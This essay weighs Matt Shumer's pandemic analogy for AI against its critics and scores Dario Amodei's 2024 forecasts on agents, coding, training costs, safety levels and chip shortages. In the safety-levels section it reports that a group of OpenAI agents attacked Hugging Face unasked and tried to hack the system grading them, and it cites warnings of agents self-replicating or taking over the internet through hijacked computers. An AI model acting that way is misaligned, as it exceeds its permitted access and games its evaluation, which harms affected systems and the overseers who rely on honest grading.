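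Matt Shumer's essay *Something Big Is Happening* has reportedly been viewed more than 80 million times, according to Wikipedia's article on it. TBPN Digest's *Matt Shumer on his 50M-view AI essay* (2026) reports that he wrote it over Super Bowl weekend to explain the situation to his parents. He could find nothing both accurate and easy to follow, and he thought Amodei's essays were rigorous but required too much technical knowledge.

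Shumer's opening mentions toilet paper, as Klein's 2023 column did, but not the doublings from the 2024 interview. It compares AI to how suddenly Covid changed ordinary life. This is a bolder claim than Klein's, because computing power or test scores can grow exponentially for years before anyone's daily life changes. Critics responded to Shumer within days, disputing his three-week timescale rather than Klein's point about doubling.

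### Nobody chooses to catch a virus

Covid infected people whether they liked it or not, but somebody has to decide to use AI. Chilson and Frazier (2026) build their reply on this difference in *Something big is happening in AI*, a commentary for Fortune. Both work with the Abundance Institute, where Neil Chilson heads AI policy. They point out that Shumer laments how few people are shaping the future but then explains that he creates whole apps by describing them in a few sentences, which anyone could do. They see AI as a tool that people direct, not "a storm or an epidemic" to wait out. They also argue that the comparison does harm, because an essay that starts with a pandemic is bound to frighten people, and frightened people miss opportunities and press legislators to restrict the technology.

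But choosing not to use AI protects a person only up to a point. A translator who refuses to use it still competes with translators who do, and a bank's customers are exposed to hackers who use it, whether or not the customers do. Shumer and his critics are closer on practical advice than they sound. He told CNBC that his core message was for working people to start using and experimenting with AI, which is roughly what Chilson and Frazier want too.

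Approvals can also delay adoption at companies that want to buy AI tools. Amodei told Patel that developers at small startups adopt tools such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, many months before a large food seller does, even though they are just as easy to install at both.

Patel called diffusion "cope", an excuse people use when a model can't do something. An AI system can read a company's files and messages in minutes, and a company can copy one that has already worked well. Hiring a person is slower and riskier, yet companies do it all the time. Patel argued that if AI could do the job, companies should find it easier to adopt than hiring new employees.

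Amodei attributes a slow start to corporate procedure and expects the effects to follow in months or a few years. If Patel is right, the start is slow because the models still lack something that better procedures can't supply. Either way, large companies will not change in three weeks as they did in March 2020, when governments ordered them to and the tools for working from home already existed.

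### One occupation at a time

Coogan, who hosts the technology show TBPN, likes Shumer's advice to talk to friends outside the industry but says he hates the analogy. He objects partly because of the S-curve and partly because of who is affected. Anyone could catch Covid at any time, so it made sense to warn everyone at once. When Coogan went through his own friends, he struggled to say what coding agents meant for them that month. One is a surgeon, and his patients still want him to operate. Another is a teacher who may face more distracted pupils, but parents are not about to hand their children to a humanoid robot. Coogan expected bottlenecks everywhere and "time to adjust".

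A comment below his essay calls AI a "reverse COVID", in which people with hands-on, face-to-face jobs have the least to worry about. Siegler, in *Love It If We Made It*, also doubts that disruption will spread as smoothly beyond coding. Weeks, who has followed AI's effects on work for almost two years, grants in *Fact checking AI claims* that the technology is advancing fast but calls the February 2020 analogy "fundamentally wrong".

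The best answer to Coogan is that software may only be the first case. Amodei told Patel that companies began reinforcement learning with mathematics contests, moved on to code and are now adding many other tasks. He said the skills models learn this way already carry over to work nobody can check automatically, though he was less sure about tasks such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars. If he is right, the programmers' experience is a better guide for lawyers and accountants than for surgeons.

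Coogan's argument is still a good reason not to tell everybody that their lives are about to change at once. It is less reassuring for people who work at a screen, and he concedes that coding agents will permanently change what software engineers do at most companies. Covid also affected workers unevenly. Office workers took their laptops home, while waiters lost their jobs and nurses kept working despite the danger. Shumer's comparison may have been about right for a junior programmer in February 2026.

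### Warnings from people with something to sell

Business AI's *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole* points out that Shumer runs OthersideAI, which makes an AI writing assistant. He also backs other AI companies, including Etched and AgentRelay. Kumar, who uses AI tools daily, went through Shumer's essay claim by claim in *Something Big Is Being Sold* and found almost nothing false. He objects that the essay strips true facts of their context, so that it reads more like a pitch than an analysis.

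Amodei and Schrittwieser also have a financial interest. By July 2025 Anthropic had raised nearly $20 billion, and a company that needs that much money benefits when investors believe in exponential growth. Alex Kantrowitz, host of the Big Technology Podcast, asked Amodei whether he simply showed investors the scaling laws and asked for a cheque. Amodei said the pitch was mainly about talent, and that Anthropic could do for $100 million what others did for a billion.

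A motive to exaggerate is a reason to check a claim, and some of these claims can be checked. METR sells no models, and its measurements supported Schrittwieser's forecast for 2026. Amodei has also asked for rules that would cost his company money. In his June essay, he calls for compulsory outside testing of the most powerful models and for a government power to block their release. A cynic could answer that such rules would burden smaller competitors more. The commercial interest is a fair reason to give less weight to staff claims that nobody outside the company can verify, such as their sense of how good an unreleased model is.

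### The alarms that came to nothing

February 2020 is a memorable example because the people who raised the alarm were right. In 1976 American officials vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came. SARS reached more than two dozen countries in 2003 and ended after about 8,000 known cases, partly because health authorities isolated patients quickly. Few people tell stories about having ignored those warnings, and anyone who reasons from Covid alone leaves out the cases in which the feared pandemic didn't happen.

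This is most damaging to Shumer's "overblown" phase. If one in ten alarms of this kind turns out to be justified, and most people dismiss all ten at first, then an alarm that most people dismiss still has a one in ten chance of being justified. The dismissal seems significant only because we know what happened in 2020.

Someone who wants to keep the comparison can offer evidence that would look different if the alarm were false, as Schrittwieser did with his trend lines and dated forecasts. They can also argue that a warning can be worth heeding even if it will probably prove wrong. If a danger has probability p and would cause a loss L, a precaution that would prevent the loss is worth taking whenever it costs less than p × L. At one chance in ten, it makes sense to spend up to a tenth of the possible loss.

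Amodei reasons in roughly this way about his own reputation. He said in 2025 that if models stop improving, everything he has warned about will seem silly and everyone will make fun of him, and that he was "totally fine with that" given the odds he saw. Ridicule would do little harm to the head of a large company, but a reader of Shumer's essay who is deciding whether to leave a profession has more to lose. Spending an afternoon trying out a new model is justified at almost any probability that the warnings are right. Giving up a career requires evidence about that particular career, which the history of Covid doesn't provide.

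## How the interview's forecasts turned out

Klein said in his introduction that Amodei expected the kinds of systems people had imagined in science fiction to arrive in "two to five years", which means between April 2026 and April 2029. Amodei never gave that range during the conversation. The forecast is also hard to score because neither man specified which science fiction it referred to.

Amodei's own forecasts were narrower and nearly all hedged. The table gives his wording from *KleinAmpdei Transcript Truncated* and counts the forecast periods from 12 April 2024.

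| Forecast | Hedge | Period | Record to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents act on computers and websites in 3 to 18 months | "I don't know" | July 2024 to October 2025 | Right |
| Agents work well in 3 to 24 months | "I'm not sure" | July 2024 to April 2026 | Right for much coding, less clear elsewhere |
| Coding agents improve faster than agents that deal with people and the real world | None | One to two years against three to four | Right so far |
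| Models then in training cost near $1 billion | "Closer" to that figure | Released by early 2025 | Probably too high |
| Models cost $5 to $10 billion | "I think" | 2025 and 2026 | Too high for 2025, unclear for 2026 |
| ASL-3 | "Could easily happen" | 2024 or 2025 | Safeguards in place May 2025, as a precaution |
| ASL-4 | "I could be wrong" | 2025 to 2028 | Open |
| Shortage of chips, data centres and power | "Sometime in the next few years" | Strain from 2026 | Right, and partly early |
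| A one-year stop in AI development is feasible | "Probably" | 2027 | Open, but Amodei now opposes a pause |

### Agents and the arithmetic of small errors

Amodei's example of an agent was a model that orders an Uber and reserves a restaurant after being told about a trip. In October 2024, six months after the interview, Anthropic released a test version of Claude that could move a cursor, click and type. The company called it cumbersome and error-prone. It completed 14.9 percent of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer work on which people manage about 72 percent. In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser. Operator's launch partners included Uber and the restaurant-booking service OpenTable.

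This was a fairly safe prediction, because Amodei ran one of the big AI companies and knew that all of them were working on such agents. It was harder to predict when agents would work well. Amodei explained his estimate with the example of a junior software engineer, who writes a line of code, runs a test, writes another test and checks the result in the app. Such chains easily reach 20 or 30 steps, and the whole chain usually fails unless each step is extremely reliable.

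If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task, it completes n steps with probability p^n.

| Accuracy per step | Success over 30 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4% | practically 0% | 7 |
| 99% | 74% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 97% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99.7% | 90% | 6,931 |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99 to 99.9 percent would hardly be noticeable to someone asking a chatbot single questions, but it would take an agent from almost never finishing a thousand-step job to succeeding more than a third of the time. Smooth technical progress can therefore produce the sudden jumps in usefulness that Amodei described. Halving the error rate also roughly doubles the length of task an agent can finish, so an error rate that halved at regular intervals would produce doubling time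 horizons like METR's.

The formula underestimates how well agents do when they notice their mistakes. An agent that makes an error on 1 percent of steps but fixes nine out of ten of those errors does as well as one with 99.9 percent accuracy. Mistakes are easier to notice in programming, where a broken program usually produces an error message, than in planning a birthday party, Klein's other example, where they don't show up until the party.

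Amodei thought agents needed one to four more generations of models, with a new generation every four to eight months. That works out at 4 to 32 months, though he gave the total as "3 to 24 months or something like that". In February 2026, 22 months after the interview, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 72.7 percent on OSWorld, about the human level. The test's makers had revised it since 2024, so the score isn't strictly comparable with that year's, but the revision can't explain most of the fivefold rise.

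He also said agents would need to be safe and controllable, and he worried about a model changing things on his computer in ways too complicated for him to understand. He did not say when that problem would be solved.

### Code first, then other work

Klein suggested that AI would master programming sooner than party planning, because code gives rapid feedback, while a good party depends on knowing the child, the guests and the parents' nerves. Amodei agreed that coding agents would advance "substantially faster". He thought Klein's distinction very accurately separated what would happen in one to two years from what would happen in three to four.

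Programming did come first. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that AI now wrote most of the code at the big AI companies, though four years earlier models could hardly write a line that made sense. In February 2026 he had told Patel that he didn't know whether he would have predicted "the specific direction of code", although he had endorsed that prediction in 2024. He may have been surprised by how far ahead code had got.

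Other computer work has started to catch up. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, product design and video animation, and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects in October 2025. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21 percent for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

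The best score therefore doubled four times in about a year. It can't keep doubling at that rate, because it would pass 100 percent within four months. A percentage score has to follow an S-curve however the underlying ability changes, and the rise from 2.5 to 41.3 percent looks explosive partly because it started near zero. But the practical change is large. A client who gave the best agent forty projects in 2025 could expect one acceptable result, and a year later could expect about sixteen.

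The index covers only work that a freelancer can deliver as files, so it doesn't test whether an agent can deal with a venue, a bakery and a dozen parents. The three to four years Amodei forecast for such tasks end in April 2027 at the earliest.

### More code, about as many jobs

AI's effects on the economy are much smaller than the rise in its test scores. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match.

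The two figures are compatible if writing code is only part of the job. Suppose coding takes up 36 percent of the time behind a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, while the other work, such as deciding what to build and checking that it does what customers want, takes as long as before. Each release then takes 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or about 77 percent of the original time, which allows 30 percent more releases. Even instantaneous coding would allow only 56 percent more, and any further gain would have to come from speeding up the other work.

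Patel had raised this problem with Amodei in February. People using coding agents reported starting many projects, but Patel saw no "renaissance of software". Amodei agreed that the number of lines AI writes is a poor measure of productivity. He said his earlier forecast, that AI would write 90 percent of code within three to six months, had come true at Anthropic and many of its customers, but he called this "a very weak criterion". In the further stages he described, AI would write all the code, then do 90 percent of today's software engineering tasks, then all of them, and finally companies would need 90 percent fewer software engineers. He expected all of this to happen, but complained that people had mistaken his forecast about code for a forecast that 90 percent fewer engineers would be needed.

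US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026), compared with 3.9 percent in April 2024, when Klein released the interview. This doesn't contradict anything Amodei told Klein, since he said disruption to the economy would be "small at first" and didn't say when it would grow. The rate can also miss some harm because it counts only people who are out of work and looking for a job. It would miss a graduate who takes a worse job because software companies have stopped hiring beginners. But anyone who took Klein's Covid comparison to mean that mass unemployment would soon follow AI's growing abilities has so far been wrong.

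### The bill for training

Amodei told Klein that models in early 2024 cost around $100 million to train, give or take a factor of two or three. He said models then in training, due later that year or in early 2025, would cost closer to $1 billion, and those in 2025 and 2026 "more towards $5 or $10 billion".

Outside estimates of training costs rose much more slowly. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues calculated in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027. Starting from Amodei's $100 million, that rate gives $240 million in 2025 and $576 million in 2026. Epoch AI later estimated the cost of Grok 4 at about $490 million. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and it used more computing power than any earlier model Epoch knew of. Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek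 and Export Controls* (2025) that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released two months after the interview, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

The forecast looks more accurate if it covers everything a company spends on computing. Epoch estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on it in 2024, mostly for research and experiments rather than the final training of models it released. But Amodei told Klein that his figures came from multiplying the number of chips by the time a company runs them to train a model, so they describe a single training run. Companies rarely publish the cost of a single run, so his range for 2026 is hard to check.

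This mistake matters for the larger argument because it means Amodei was partly wrong about what would make agents possible. He thought they mainly needed "a little bit more scale", along with some work on how to apply reinforcement learning. They arrived about when he expected, but apparently without the tenfold jumps in spending per model. Reinforcement learning contributed more than he had suggested.

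### Safety levels three and four

When Amodei said ASL-3 could easily come that year or the next, Klein answered, "Oh, Jesus Christ." Amodei's rough test for reaching ASL-3 was whether a model substantially raised the risk of biological attacks compared with a Google search, perhaps by accounting for 20 percent of the total risk.

Anthropic announced its ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025 alongside a new model, Claude Opus 4, as Crouse (2025) reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*. One set uses additional AI systems to monitor conversations and block help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Another set protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Because the weights form a very large file, limiting how fast data can leave Anthropic's computers gives its staff time to notice a theft.

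Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need the stronger safeguards. Its policy requires them when a model reaches a threshold or when the company can't yet show that the model is comfortably below it. Amodei was therefore right about when the safeguards would be needed under the policy, but it was still uncertain whether the model had the capability they were meant to address. By September 2026, in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic was treating that model as having reached the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. That threshold concerns help with known types of these weapons.

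The upper threshold, for novel weapons, is the closest current equivalent to the biological part of ASL-4. Anthropic judged in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), though he doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump. Whether a model has reached ASL-4 depends partly on how the level is defined, and Anthropic had not finished defining it in 2024. Amodei described it loosely then as a model that could greatly strengthen a state's offensive abilities or come close to copying itself and surviving "in the wild".

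Events have since moved towards his forecast on that last point. In 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, although nobody had asked them to, and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Amodei warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents might take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. Such a takeover would be well within the ASL-4 he described to Klein, and the period he gave for reaching that level runs to the end of 2028.

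The Hugging Face attack was also close to what Amodei had hoped for in 2024, a lesson without bloodshed. Nobody was hurt, the economic damage was minimal, and he gave the attack as one of his two main reasons for wanting to slow AI development. But it came a year later than he had imagined and involved hacking rather than biological weapons.

Safety levels are a weaker test of Amodei's foresight than a benchmark such as the Remote Labor Index, because he runs Anthropic, which defines the levels, tests its own models and decides when to apply the safeguards.

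### A stop in 2027

In 2024 Amodei considered what would happen if a model reached a danger threshold and nobody understood its inner workings well enough. He said that stopping for a year in 2027 was "probably feasible", but that stopping for ten years would be really hard because other countries would keep building and the economic pressure would be immense.

With 2027 a month away, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He still says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, so the conditional plan of 2024 survives in some form. Rather than a pause, he proposes a slower pace, and Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. That delay at one company is a small part of the extra year or two before models reach critical abilities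 that he wrote in September could greatly reduce the danger.

### Chips and electricity

Amodei said Anthropic had the computing power it needed for 2024 and probably for 2025. From 2026 to 2028, he expected demand to strain the semiconductor industry, which still mostly made chips for ordinary computers. He predicted a "big supply crunch" in chips, data centres and energy within a few years.

Electricity ran short first. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that the company had chips it couldn't plug in because it lacked buildings with power for them. In PJM, the largest US electricity market, the price of guaranteed generating capacity rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $329 for 2026–27, and the market's independent monitor largely blamed data centres. Memory chips also became much more expensive from late 2025, as manufacturers shifted production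 to chips for AI. These shortages made computing more expensive and slowed construction, but models kept improving.

### Amodei's own verdict

In February 2026 Amodei told Patel that the technology had gone "about as I expected", "plus or minus a year or two here and there". He meant the general progress of models from the level of a smart high-school student to that of a smart college student, and then to the beginnings of doctoral and professional work. That margin is generous for the forecasts he gave Klein, several of which covered less than two years. An agent that arrived two years later than he forecast would still fall within it.

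By September, Amodei was describing faster progress. CBS News, labelling a clip from its interview with him, paraphrased him as saying he hadn't appreciated how fast AI would progress. In his essay that month, he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build its successors.

The two verdicts are compatible, since the first came before the summer. The second is harder to reconcile with what Amodei told Klein in 2024, when he was most confident that the underlying technology would advance smoothly and least confident about how society would react. Two years later, the technology's progress had changed speed enough to alarm him, and the unemployment rate had barely changed.
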